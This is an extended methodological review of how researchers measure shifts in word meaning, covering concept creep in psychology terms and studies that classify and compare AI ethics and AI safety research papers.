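Larger models trained only on old texts now exist, but their cut-off dates need checking. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English texts published between 1700 and 1913. The team removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the scans, then measured how well the model predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less well than those of earlier events, while a modern model showed little difference between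 the two. The paper also cites an earlier model that could name the US president in 1936, although its training texts were supposed to end in 1930.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had even more trouble because collections of old Chinese books often lack publication dates. In the first attempt at a corpus ending in 1840, each book was dated by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After redating the books and deleting suspect paragraphs, Liu still found later prefaces, modern editors' notes and at least four books that were probably written after 1840. The punctuation is also modern.

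The effective cut-off of Liu's final model is earlier than its name suggests. The model gets worse at predicting accounts of events from about the 1820s, because the court chronicles that dominate its later training material end in 1820. A model's training data can therefore include texts from after its cut-off and still cover little about the years just before it. For "AI ethics", it would be just as important to check that a dated model was trained on enough specialist writing on AI.

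Suitable models may already exist for this case. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions ChronoBERT, a series of models with yearly cut-offs from 1999 to 2024, built to test financial forecasts without using information from the future. The 1999 version could be used to analyze articles from the 1990s without influence from later uses of the phrase. But vectors from the 1999 and 2024 versions would have different coordinates, so comparing them directly would reintroduce the alignment problem. It would be safer to use each version to sort the same passages into senses and compare the results.

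### The practitioners' reply

Researchers who use these methods mostly accept the criticisms and recommend using several methods together. Zichert and Simons expect this to remain the default until someone establishes how reliably language models capture conceptual change. They also want researchers to read passages and check whether genre or the number of publications is affecting a measure. Sommerauer and Fokkens recommend stating testable predictions in advance, training several models, and choosing control words that resemble the words under study but lack the property expected to cause the change.

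Combining methods protects well against the effects of random starting values and the quirks of one type of vector. It protects less well against a change in sources, because word counts, static vectors and contextual vectors are all computed from the same texts. In the example of the two kinds of journal, all three would probably detect a shift towards harm, and their agreement would add little evidence that the meaning had changed. Goworek and Dubossarsky also note that each measure rests on its own assumption about what counts as change, so two sound methods may disagree because they measure different things.

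Control words and close reading are more useful here because they test the interpretation as well as the calculation. But reading takes time. In 2021, Hengchen and colleagues knew of only one study that had checked a system's suggestions by reading a fairly large sample of sentences, and it covered a single word, although other projects had paid for extensive annotation. Researchers can also insert artificial changes into real texts to see whether a method finds them. This is cheaper but doesn't show whether a change in the original texts is real.

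### A test plan for "AI ethics"

To test the claim that "AI ethics" mainly meant the conduct of machines in the 1990s and mainly means harm from deployed systems in the 2020s, a researcher would first have to find enough early uses of the phrase, which is difficult. The earliest use as a keyword that Gao and colleagues found dates from 2008, so the researcher would have to search the full texts of 1990s publications for the phrase and for variants such as "ethics of AI" and "artificial intelligence ethics". Adding "machine ethics" or "computer ethics" would enlarge the sample but would test a different claim, about an idea with several names.

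1. **Fix the claim and the texts.** Before looking at the results, write down the senses, allow "none of these", and choose the types of publication. Remove duplicates and take only one use from each document, so that a single long article can't create a new sense.

2. **Equalise the samples.** If there are 50 usable passages from the 1990s, draw 50 from the 2020s, and repeat the draw many times to see how much the result varies. Using thousands of later passages would make rare senses easier to find in the later period than in the earlier one.

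3. **Hold the venue mix constant.** Draw the same number of passages from philosophy journals, computer science conferences, policy publications and newspapers in each period. Leave out any type of publication that exists in only one period, then report the result for the full mix separately.

4. **Shuffle the dates.** Reassign the dates at random at least 1,000 times and recalculate the divergence each time. With 50 passages per period and three senses, chance would produce a divergence above about 0.04 bits only one time in twenty. With 10 passages, the threshold would be roughly 0.2 bits, so even a large change would be hard to establish. Shuffle only within each type of publication, because the 0.17 bits caused by a changing mix of journals would easily pass an ordinary shuffle.

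5. **Compare stable words.** Measure "medical ethics" and "AI research" in the same publications, with the same sample sizes. A similar shift in "medical ethics" would suggest that writing about ethics had changed in general. A similar shift in "AI research" would point to the changing meaning of "AI" or to news about the technology. These comparisons need a measure based on vectors, such as SAMD, because the senses of "AI ethics" don't apply to the other phrases.

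6. **Change the model.** Repeat the vector measurements with at least two types of model, and with several random starts if the method trains its own vectors. Include a model with a cut-off in or near the 1990s. If only one model finds a shift, the claim is too fragile to publish as history.

7. **Read a random sample.** Give two people up to 100 passages from each period, in random order and without dates. Hide names such as "ChatGPT" that would reveal the period. Ask the readers to record the sense of "AI ethics" and, separately, the case under discussion, such as a care robot or hiring software. With 100 passages, an estimated share of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

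Recording the cases separately lets the readers distinguish a new topic from a new sense. If the cases change from medical expert systems to chatbots but the shares of the senses stay about the same, the claim that the meaning changed fails, even if the vectors have moved a long way. If harm becomes the dominant sense within each type of publication, and the stable phrases don't show a similar shift, a change in meaning is the best explanation.

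## Testing whether harm-related concepts have widened

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam of the University of Melbourne proposed that psychology's concepts of harm, such as "trauma" and "bullying", had widened over recent decades, and called the process "concept creep". He began with case studies of how psychologists define their terms. His research group and others have since tested for this widening in large collections of dated texts.

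### Milder cases and new kinds of case

A concept creeps "vertically" when people extend it to milder cases, and "horizontally" when they extend it to new kinds of case. In *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, Haslam, Tse and De Deyne illustrate both with "bullying". In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Researchers later extended it vertically to single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to adults in workplaces and intimidation online.

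*The Creeping Concept of Trauma* (Haslam and McGrath, 2020) describes harm as the theme that creeping concepts share, so the hypothesis predicts that words unrelated to harm should not show the same pattern. Haslam links the process to a growing sensitivity to harm in Western societies, and expects the wider concepts to spread from academic writing into general use. He thinks the effects are mixed. A concept of abuse that includes neglect draws attention to children whom people used to overlook, but a wide concept of mental disorder may lead people to treat ordinary unhappiness as illness.

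### Five words in two corpora

Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, tested the hypothesis on "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma". They used about 826,000 abstracts from psychology journals and 254,000 general American texts, both from 1970 to 2017. The general texts came from COHA and a companion corpus of contemporary English. They removed academic articles from the general texts to avoid overlap with the psychology abstracts.

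To measure how varied a word's contexts were, they drew 50 occurrences of the word from each decade. They represented each occurrence by the average word2vec vector of up to nine words on either side, then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. They repeated the draw ten times. A low average similarity means the word appears in varied contexts, which they took as a sign of a broad concept. They also tracked how close each concept's vector was to those of particular words, such as "workplace".

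| Concept | Variety of contexts in psychology | Variety of contexts in general texts | Closer associations in psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Addiction" | Rose gradually from the 1970s | Rose slightly after the 1990s | Gaming, internet, smartphone |
| "Bullying" | Rose from the 1990s to the 2000s, then fell | Little change | Workplace, cyber |
| "Harassment" | Rose steeply from the 1980s to the 1990s, then levelled off | Rose in the 2000s | Online, cyber |
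| "Prejudice" | Fell in the 2010s | Kept rising | Anti-gay, microassault |
| "Trauma" | Rose only slightly | Hard to judge, with few uses before the 1990s | Psychological, less physical |

Vylomova and Haslam write in their abstract that most of the concepts became broader and milder. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they write that since the 1990s "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" have broadened, while "trauma" and "prejudice" have been relatively static.

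"Addiction" is the clearest evidence of widening, because its contexts became more varied over several decades and its new neighbours are the behavioural addictions that Haslam had described. The evidence from "harassment" is much weaker, because most of the increase in variety came between the 1980s and the 1990s, and Vylomova and Haslam say the 1980s texts contain too few uses of the word for reliable vectors.

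The variety of contexts in which "trauma" appears hardly grew, which fits poorly with the hypothesis or perhaps shows a weakness in the measure. According to Haslam and McGrath, the word was almost 25 times as frequent in psychology abstracts in 2018 as in the 1970s. They also trace a long expansion in its definitions. The first edition of the DSM, the American psychiatric manual, used "trauma" and related words 76 times in 1952, almost always about head injuries, whereas later definitions included psychological harm. The measure may have missed this expansion because it registers only how varied the contexts are. If papers on psychological trauma replace papers on physical injury, the contexts change without becoming more varied.

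The evidence that the concepts expanded to include milder cases, known as vertical creep, is weak. Vylomova and Haslam concede that their methods are less able to detect this change, and they could only infer it from a concept's neighbours. "Prejudice" moved closer to "microinsult" and "microassault", terms for subtle slights. But "trauma" moved closer to both "mild" and "severe", and remained closer to "severe".

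Some of the neighbours also seem wrong for their decade. "Cyberbullying" is near the top of the list for "bullying" in the 1990s, and "microinsult" is on the list for "prejudice" in the 1980s, though hardly anyone used either word then. This is probably because Vylomova and Haslam started each decade's model from vectors trained on the whole corpus, so a word that barely occurs in a decade keeps roughly the position that later texts gave it. That starting point probably makes the decades look more alike than they were, so it would hide real change more often than produce false change.

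The concepts changed less in the general texts than in the psychology abstracts. This fits the idea that concepts widen first in academic writing. But "prejudice" kept widening in general texts after it had narrowed in psychology, which is hard to explain if the public was following the experts.

### Measuring sentiment, breadth and intensity

*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) separately measures how varied a concept's uses are, how intense its meaning is, and how positive or negative it is. A single score for variety can't show whether a concept has become milder or more negative.

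**Sentiment** is how positive or negative the surrounding words are. The scores come from a list of 13,915 English words that Americans had rated from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). For each year, Baes and colleagues took the rated words within five places of the target and averaged their scores:

Sentiment = Σ n(c) × v(c) / Σ n(c)

Here n(c) is the number of times word c appears near the target that year, and v(c) is its rating. If the only rated neighbours were "care" (rated 7, appearing 60 times) and "crisis" (rated 2.5, appearing 40 times), the sentiment would be 5.2. These ratings are invented. The method ignores what a sentence says about the target. A plea to end the stigma of mental illness would usually lower the score, because "stigma" is an unpleasant word.

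**Breadth** is again the variety of contexts, but with a vector for each whole sentence from a pretrained language model. For n sentences s₁ to sₙ, it is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

Breadth = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ [1 − cos(sᵢ, sⱼ)], over all pairs with i < j

Baes and colleagues drew up to 50 sentences from each five-year period, which gives 1,225 pairs, and repeated the draw ten times.

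**Intensity** has two measures. One is the average "arousal" of the surrounding words, calculated like sentiment but with words rated from calm to agitated. The other is the share of uses in which one of 11 adjectives, such as "severe" or "serious", modifies the term. The adjectives are counted because people who increasingly write "serious mental illness" may feel that "mental illness" alone has become too weak.

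Baes and colleagues applied the framework to "mental health" and "mental illness" from 1970 to 2016, using psychology abstracts and general texts from the same sources as the five-word study. They included the neutral word "perception" for comparison. The table gives the trends from their results section.

| Term and corpus | Sentiment | Breadth | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mental health", psychology | Fell | Rose | Rose |
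| "Mental health", general | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| "Mental illness", psychology | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| "Mental illness", general | Rose | No trend reported | No trend |
| "Perception", psychology | No trend | Rose | Rose |
| "Perception", general | Fell | Rose | Rose |

Sentiment trended upward only for "mental illness" in general texts, which fits the view that the public now attaches less stigma to it. The printed results are not fully consistent, since Baes and colleagues write in their discussion that "mental health" had no arousal trend in the general corpus. The ratings covered only about half of the words near the two target terms in the general corpus, compared with more than four-fifths in the psychology corpus.

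In psychology abstracts, both target terms broadened, as the hypothesis predicts, but so did "perception", which has no obvious connection to harm. The abstracts may have come to cover more subjects, which would make the contexts of almost any word more varied. Baes and colleagues answer that the year usually explained more of the variation in scores for the target terms than for "perception". But this measures how closely the scores followed a straight line, not how far the concept widened. They also recommend measuring change against a baseline for the whole corpus and repeating the analysis with shuffled dates.

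*Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* describes a further difficulty in comparing the spread of two words' vectors. An ordinary significance test can indicate a difference in spread when the vectors differ only in direction. The paper proposes reflecting one set of vectors so that both sets point the same way on average before shuffling them. The reflection doesn't change the spread of either set.

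The intensity results are hard to reconcile with vertical creep. In psychology, the arousal score for words around "mental illness" rose, though one would expect calmer words if people were applying the term to milder conditions. Writers used severity adjectives with the term more often, then less often. Baes and colleagues suggest that writers may have added "serious" because the bare term had weakened, and that the higher arousal and the added adjectives may both reflect growing concern. Each explanation is plausible, but a fall in arousal would also have been consistent with vertical creep. Unless researchers say in advance which result would count against vertical creep, this part of the framework is a weak test of it.

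### Checking the measures

In *LSC-Eval*, Baes, Merx and colleagues (2025) tested whether the three measures respond to known kinds of change. They took sentences containing any of six terms, including "abuse" and "trauma", from psychology abstracts. For sentiment and intensity, they had GPT-4o rewrite each sentence to make it more positive or negative, or more or less intense. For breadth, they took sentences about related terms and replaced those terms with the target term. They then mixed increasing proportions of the altered sentences with natural ones.

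All three scores moved in the intended direction and stayed flat in control samples where the proportions did not change. A general change score based on XL-LEXEME did not detect the changes in sentiment and intensity, and it detected the added breadth for only two of the six terms. A researcher who relied on that score might not notice if "AI ethics" became a term of abuse.

The breadth test proves less than the other two. Putting "trauma" into a sentence about something else gives the word a new context, so the score should rise. But the experiment can't distinguish a wider concept from a wider range of subjects, because the substitution changes both. The LSC-Eval paper calls breadth "complex and contested" and leaves open whether the score can detect a new sense.

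A test by researchers outside the Melbourne group raises a similar problem for severity. Two earlier studies had combined sentiment and arousal into one severity score. One found that "trauma" had become less severe in psychology abstracts, consistent with vertical creep. The other found that "anxiety" and "depression" had become more severe in both academic and general texts, contrary to its hypothesis.

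*Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (Pisl et al., 2025) repeated the measurement on the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The severity of "depression" rose by about 0.2 points, from an average level of 7.8. "Anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant trend, but "trauma" appeared only 1,559 times, so the study could have missed a modest decline in its severity.

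Pisl and colleagues then scored each text by how close its words were to the vocabulary of mental health. Once the statistical model included that score, the year no longer had a significant effect on the severity of "depression". There was no trend within the mental health texts alone or within the economic texts alone. The researchers conclude that the word came to appear more often in discussions of mental health, where the language is more distressing, but kept the same meaning.

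That conclusion depends on what counts as a shift in meaning. Economic depression and depressive illness are different senses of "depression". If the illness sense became more common relative to the economic one, many linguists would call that semantic change. Controlling for context removes this kind of change from the measurement. Pisl and colleagues do show, however, that the rise in severity is not evidence that people came to regard depressive illness as more serious.

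Pisl and colleagues also found that the names of specific disorders, taken together, had become less severe, which is consistent with vertical creep. But of the 19 names common enough to examine separately, 18 showed no trend and one became more severe. The overall decline in severity may therefore come from a change in which disorders the newspaper wrote about.

### A wider concept or more subjects

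Greater breadth can have more than one cause even when the measurement is sound. Suppose a word has several senses, where pᵢ is the share of sense i and dᵢⱼ is the average distance between a use in sense i and a use in sense j. In a large sample, breadth is then

Breadth = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

A researcher cannot tell from the breadth score alone whether a rarer sense has become more common or the distance within each sense has grown. For example, if a word has two senses with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the average distance is 0.3 within each sense and 0.6 between them, its breadth is 0.82 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.6, or about 0.35. Breadth rises to about 0.43 if the rarer sense grows to a share of 0.3, or if the shares stay the same and the distance within each sense grows to 0.39.

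*Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation* (Baes and Haslam, 2026) measured the breadth of meaning of "schizophrenia" in 109,940 sentences from American news between 1985 and 2025. Breadth rose by about 0.015 over the 40 years, or 0.008 after adjusting for how often the word occurred. The change is small but statistically clear.

Baes and Haslam then estimated how common each sense was by adapting Cassotti and Tahmasebi's method of matching real uses to synthetic examples. They set the cut-offs using samples of sentences labelled by human annotators. On average, 95 percent of the classified uses had the psychiatric sense, 4 percent had the metaphorical sense of contradiction, and 1 percent had the mistaken sense of "split personality". These shares barely changed over time.

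The estimates are imperfect. About 16 percent of uses fell below every cut-off, and metaphors may be common among them. The program could also hardly distinguish the psychiatric sense from the split-personality sense, because their average vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.999. Still, a large shift towards metaphor would probably have shown up, and these problems don't overturn the main finding that breadth can rise while the balance of senses stays the same.

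Baes and Haslam acknowledge that a rise in breadth does not prove that a word has gained a new sense, and they recommend checking what share of uses each sense accounts for whenever breadth increases. They attribute the rise to the word appearing in a wider range of contexts, including reports on treatment, law and policy. A follow-up analysis suggested more variety within the psychiatric sense, although they did not formally separate this from shifts between senses. They regard the pattern as closest to horizontal creep, because the concept keeps its core meaning while people use it in more settings.

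Horizontal creep occurs when a concept takes in something it previously left out, as when psychologists began to count neglect as abuse. Treating a word's appearance in new contexts as horizontal creep stretches the idea too far. A court report about a defendant with schizophrenia refers to the same illness as a report from a clinic, so the concept need not have widened. To show that it had, a researcher would have to establish that people now apply the word to conditions they would once have excluded.

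"Bullying" comes closer to meeting that standard. Its neighbours moved towards workplaces and the internet, and there is independent evidence that psychologists dropped conditions from their definitions. The independent evidence on mental disorders is mixed. Haslam and colleagues describe a review of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the DSM. The review found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses widened, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

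### Using the design for other concepts

Research on concept creep is a good model despite these problems, mainly because it starts with a prediction that can fail. A researcher who only asks whether a word has changed over 40 years will almost always find that it has. Haslam predicted that concepts would become wider and milder, so the static result for "prejudice" and the rising severity of "depression" counted against him, and his group and its colleagues published such results. Comparing psychology texts with general texts was also informative, since "mental health" broadened in one and narrowed in the other.

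The claim that concept creep is specific to harm-related concepts has been tested much less. Vylomova and Haslam's study included no neutral words, and the only neutral word in the 2024 study widened. A better design would match each harm-related word with several neutral words of similar frequency and state beforehand how much more the harm-related words must widen to support the claim.

Vylomova and Haslam suggest "safety" as one of the next concepts to examine. One could predict that "AI safety" has widened from catastrophes to everyday harms such as biased hiring software. To test this, readers would record the kind and severity of harm in each passage without seeing its date, and do the same for "aviation safety" as a comparison. The prediction would fail if everyday harms were as common in the early passages on AI safety as in the later ones, no matter how much the breadth score had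 risen.

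## Sorting research papers into AI ethics and AI safety

Asking readers to record the kind of harm in each passage is an example of coding, in which people sort texts into categories that a researcher has defined in writing. Several teams have sorted whole papers in this or a similar way to measure how much research belongs to AI ethics and how much to AI safety. People or a language model assign each paper to one category, and a second coder repeats part of the work to check that the two agree. The researcher then plots each category's share of papers by year.

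### Writing the rules and following them

Researchers call the written instructions for sorting papers a codebook. According to *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a codebook defines each category and the boundaries between labels. The boundaries are usually harder to define. Almost anyone would file a study of racist hiring software under ethics, but the codebook also needs a rule for a study of the racist jokes a chatbot tells after a user has tricked it.

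Coders can disagree because the codebook itself is unclear. In an example from *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), independent coders using a codebook for "credit claiming" reached an agreement of only about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a language model may label texts by the general idea of "protest" it picked up in training and make little use of the researcher's definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by swapping the definitions in three political codebooks. For instance, the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally", so a model that followed the codebook would label marches as rallies.

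For American protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions in 11 percent of cases and gave the original label in 56 percent. The corresponding figures were 13 and 21 percent for political violence in Pakistan, and 3 and 30 percent for party platforms. Further training on human-labelled texts made models more accurate and more likely to keep the original labels, but not reliably more responsive to the definitions.

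A researcher who gives "AI safety" an unusual definition should check that the model applies it. Larger models may do this better, and a swapped definition would be strange for anyone to follow.

### Ethics and safety at ten conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Machine learning conferences supplied 76.5 percent of the papers, language-processing conferences 21.1 percent, and three conferences on ethics and society 2.5 percent. They used a language model because keywords are ambiguous. For example, "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term.

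The ethics class covers harms AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The safety class covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A third class covers the reliability and explainability of narrower systems, and a fourth covers everything else. The codebook also has rules for borderline subjects.

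| Subject | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Social bias in language models | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models |
| Interpretability | Safety if it gives general insight into how models work; ethics if it explains decisions to the people affected |
| Privacy | Ethics for methods that protect data; safety for attacks that extract data from large language models |
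| Robustness to attack | Safety for large language models and agents; reliability for narrow vision models |

In the first stage, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read each title and abstract and kept 8,374 papers as possibly about ethics or safety. It put unclear cases in one of these two classes rather than excluding them. In the second stage, another version of the model, using a prompt of about 4,100 words, scored how central ethics or safety was to each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it was only a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

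Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 160 in 2023 (1.5 percent) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share stayed between about 5 and 7 percent. Safety narrowly passed ethics in 2025, when the ethics share was 6.0 percent. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, safety papers made up 6.4 percent and ethics papers 4.2 percent.

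To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat samples of the work.

| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as ethics or safety, or drop | 98% | 0.89 |
| Concern is central enough to count | 85% | 0.46 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |
| Abstract names Black communities | 100%, rounded | 0.91 |

The same 85 percent agreement gives two very different kappas because most papers passed the centrality test, so two models would often agree on that test by chance. Gwet's AC1, which works better when most items fall into one category, is 0.79.

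One of the two researchers then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's label in 96 cases. The study's model was right in 29 of 34 cases on centrality, but in only 12 of 30 on the first-stage decision to keep or drop a paper. In all 18 mistakes, it kept a paper it should have dropped, which the second stage could still remove. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this check can't find papers that both models mislabeled in the same way.

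### How far the growth depends on the rules

Safety's share grew thirteenfold, from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, but that multiple depends heavily on the centrality score. Silva and Oduro report that in every year the share of papers kept after the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share, and they take this as evidence that the trend is sound. This supports a rise of about six points, but adding 1.5 points to both figures gives a rise from 2.0 to 7.9 percent, which is only fourfold.

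Safety's lead over ethics is more fragile. It was 69 papers in 2025, and a different rule for what counts as safety or ethics could easily reverse it. Interpretability and monitoring made up 32.5 percent of that year's safety papers, and privacy made up about 22 percent of ethics papers. Someone could reasonably object to including either, since much interpretability research doesn't address a particular danger and much privacy research is mathematics. The table shows roughly how the two fields would compare without them.

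| Rule | Safety in 2025 | Ethics in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Safety without interpretability and monitoring | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| Ethics without privacy | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| Both changes | 4.3% | 4.7% |

Safety rises steeply under all these rules, but whether it passes ethics depends on which one a reader prefers.

The rule on robustness may also have produced some of the measured growth in the safety class. Under this rule, an attack on an image classifier counts as reliability research, while a similar attack on a large language model counts as safety research. Researchers who switched from image classifiers to language models between 2020 and 2025 would have entered the safety class even if they saw their work as unchanged. Yearly figures for the reliability class would show how large this effect was.

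### Findings that are true by construction

Silva and Oduro call their definitions a design choice and explain that their models "do not learn from the data what counts as safety". They chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. Under this definition, a paper on racial bias in a language model normally counts as ethics, whatever its authors call it. Silva and Oduro therefore describe the finding that research on race falls under ethics as "partly true by construction".

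Three added measures are meant not to depend on the class labels. One is how often safety papers mention race. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 do, and none names Black communities. This measure isn't really independent of the labels, because most papers on racial bias had already been put in the ethics class under the sorting rules.

The vocabulary that abstracts use for racial harm is better evidence. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the harm in the language of safety. But the first model's prompt included each paper's class before the question about vocabulary, and the second model received the same class, so the label could have influenced both models' answers.

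The most reliable measure is where the papers appeared, because publication venues are on record. The three ethics conferences published 55 percent of the race-focused papers, though they account for only 2.5 percent of the corpus. However, Silva and Oduro looked for race-focused papers only within the ethics and safety classes, so the 55 percent figure excludes any in the rest of the corpus.

About 11 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. This gap also comes partly from the coding rules. Catastrophic risk alone does not count as such a harm, so an abstract that discussed only the risk of human extinction would be coded the same as one that mentioned no harm.

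Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, Silva and Oduro also make the political argument that AI safety protects a narrow idea of humanity that leaves out Black people, and that the movement's intellectual roots lie partly in eugenics. They stated in advance which results would contradict their expectations, and they found none of those results.

The counts show that researchers in the safety class rarely write about race in their abstracts, but they can't establish the argument about why. The numbers would be much the same if people who study racial bias simply sent their work to ethics conferences. Accepting the measurements therefore doesn't require accepting the explanation, though there may be other grounds for it.

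### Fields defined by venue and laboratory

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers mostly by where they came from. Their ethics corpus has 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT, the two main AI ethics conferences, going back to 2018. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so they built a corpus of 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and researchers. These include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on risks from advanced AI, as well as Google Research and Meta.

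Including laboratories makes sense because safety researchers often publish preprints and blog posts instead of conference papers. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints and blog posts, which may partly explain why only 28 of their safety papers were mainly about AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

But selecting papers by source also brings in work that few people would call safety research. For example, one paper in the safety corpus presents a faster way to generate images. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it under the risk of malicious deepfakes.

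The ethics corpus has the opposite problem because it leaves out machine learning and language conferences, where 66 percent of ethics papers appeared by Silva and Oduro's count. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest of these conferences, concern privacy, while those at AIES and FAccT more often deal with governance, participation and accountability. The two corpora therefore probably differ more than the two fields do. They also can't show which field grew faster, because their sizes depend on how the researchers collected the papers.

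Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured whether the writing in AI ethics and AI safety papers became more alike. For each year, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors of every ethics paper and every safety paper, then averaged the results. The average rose over time, mainly because safety papers became more similar to the average ethics paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI ethics and AI safety may be converging in meaning, but warn that AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more uniform. Another likely cause of the similarity is that both fields now study language models.

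Their best-known figure is that 95.4 percent of papers showed "disengagement" from the other field. GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, read the full text of nearly every paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the concerns of both. Papers that scored 1 or 2 on both scales counted as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns together without discussing the tensions between them, 59 tried to bridge the fields and 32 confronted the other side. Confrontation was more common among ethics papers (1.5 percent) than safety papers (0.3 percent).

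Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores only show that engagement is missing. A paper on the inner workings of a small model, with no reason to discuss fairness, gets the same label as a paper whose author thinks fairness research is a distraction. A paper that cites the other field in passing also gets that label. The simpler figures, that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field, are easier to interpret. Even these need a comparison, since nobody knows how often papers in a field like computer vision discuss robotics.

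The scores were also hard to agree on. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model gave kappas of only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62 but meant the two sets of scores were no longer independent.

Those 272 papers included every paper that the model had first placed outside the disengagement category, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 it had placed in it. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, about 3 percent of the rest could still have been wrong, adding another 100 engaged papers. Disengagement would remain above 90 percent, but the number of engaged papers would be much higher than 163.

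### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those containing at least one of 216 keywords. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers whose main contribution was to ethics or safety, which left 6,442. Finally, they sorted these by keyword, counting papers with only safety keywords as safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609).

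They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations are between authors in the same field, significantly more than in networks with shuffled labels. This is good evidence of separation, but the figure may be too high. The separate rates of 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics combine to give exactly 83.1 percent if every author belongs to one field or the other. Yet 51 percent of the authors in the network have a mixed record. These authors are the most likely to connect the fields, and the calculation seems to have left them out or assigned each of them to one side.

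Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the fields are fragile, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When they shuffled the ethics and safety labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from a few people having a great many co-authors in the network as a whole, rather than from the division between ethics and safety.

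The validation figure also needs correcting. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 for two annotators who checked 120 decisions, but 0.925 is the share of decisions on which they agreed (111 of 120). If each annotator had accepted half of the papers, kappa would be 0.85, which is still high.

Roytburg and Miller find almost as many safety papers as ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro find about half as many. The two corpora overlap heavily, so Silva and Oduro could match 4,317 papers and compare the labels. The table shows how their first stage classified the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics or safety. It leaves out 344 papers on explainability.

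| Class in Roytburg and Miller | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety (1,882 papers) | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

The studies mostly agree about ethics but hardly agree about safety. Roytburg and Miller defined safety broadly, as making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. This accounts for the 31 percent that Silva and Oduro classified under reliability.

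The 32.1 percent in general machine learning are harder to explain by a definition. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system learns not to overestimate how well untried actions will work. If they are right, many of these papers are false matches that the language model failed to remove. Roytburg and Miller also lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which would probably have raised their count of safety papers further, since 2025 was the peak year for safety in Silva and Oduro's data.

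### Coding alignment by hand

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, used human coders to study what language-technology researchers are trying to achieve when they "align" a system with what society finds desirable. They started with more than 34,000 abstracts from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. Keywords and a topic model reduced these to 790. Three master's students read all 790 and judged that 497 were about alignment, so more than a third of the papers that passed the automatic filters were off topic. The final set contains 281 papers on text that have a social aim.

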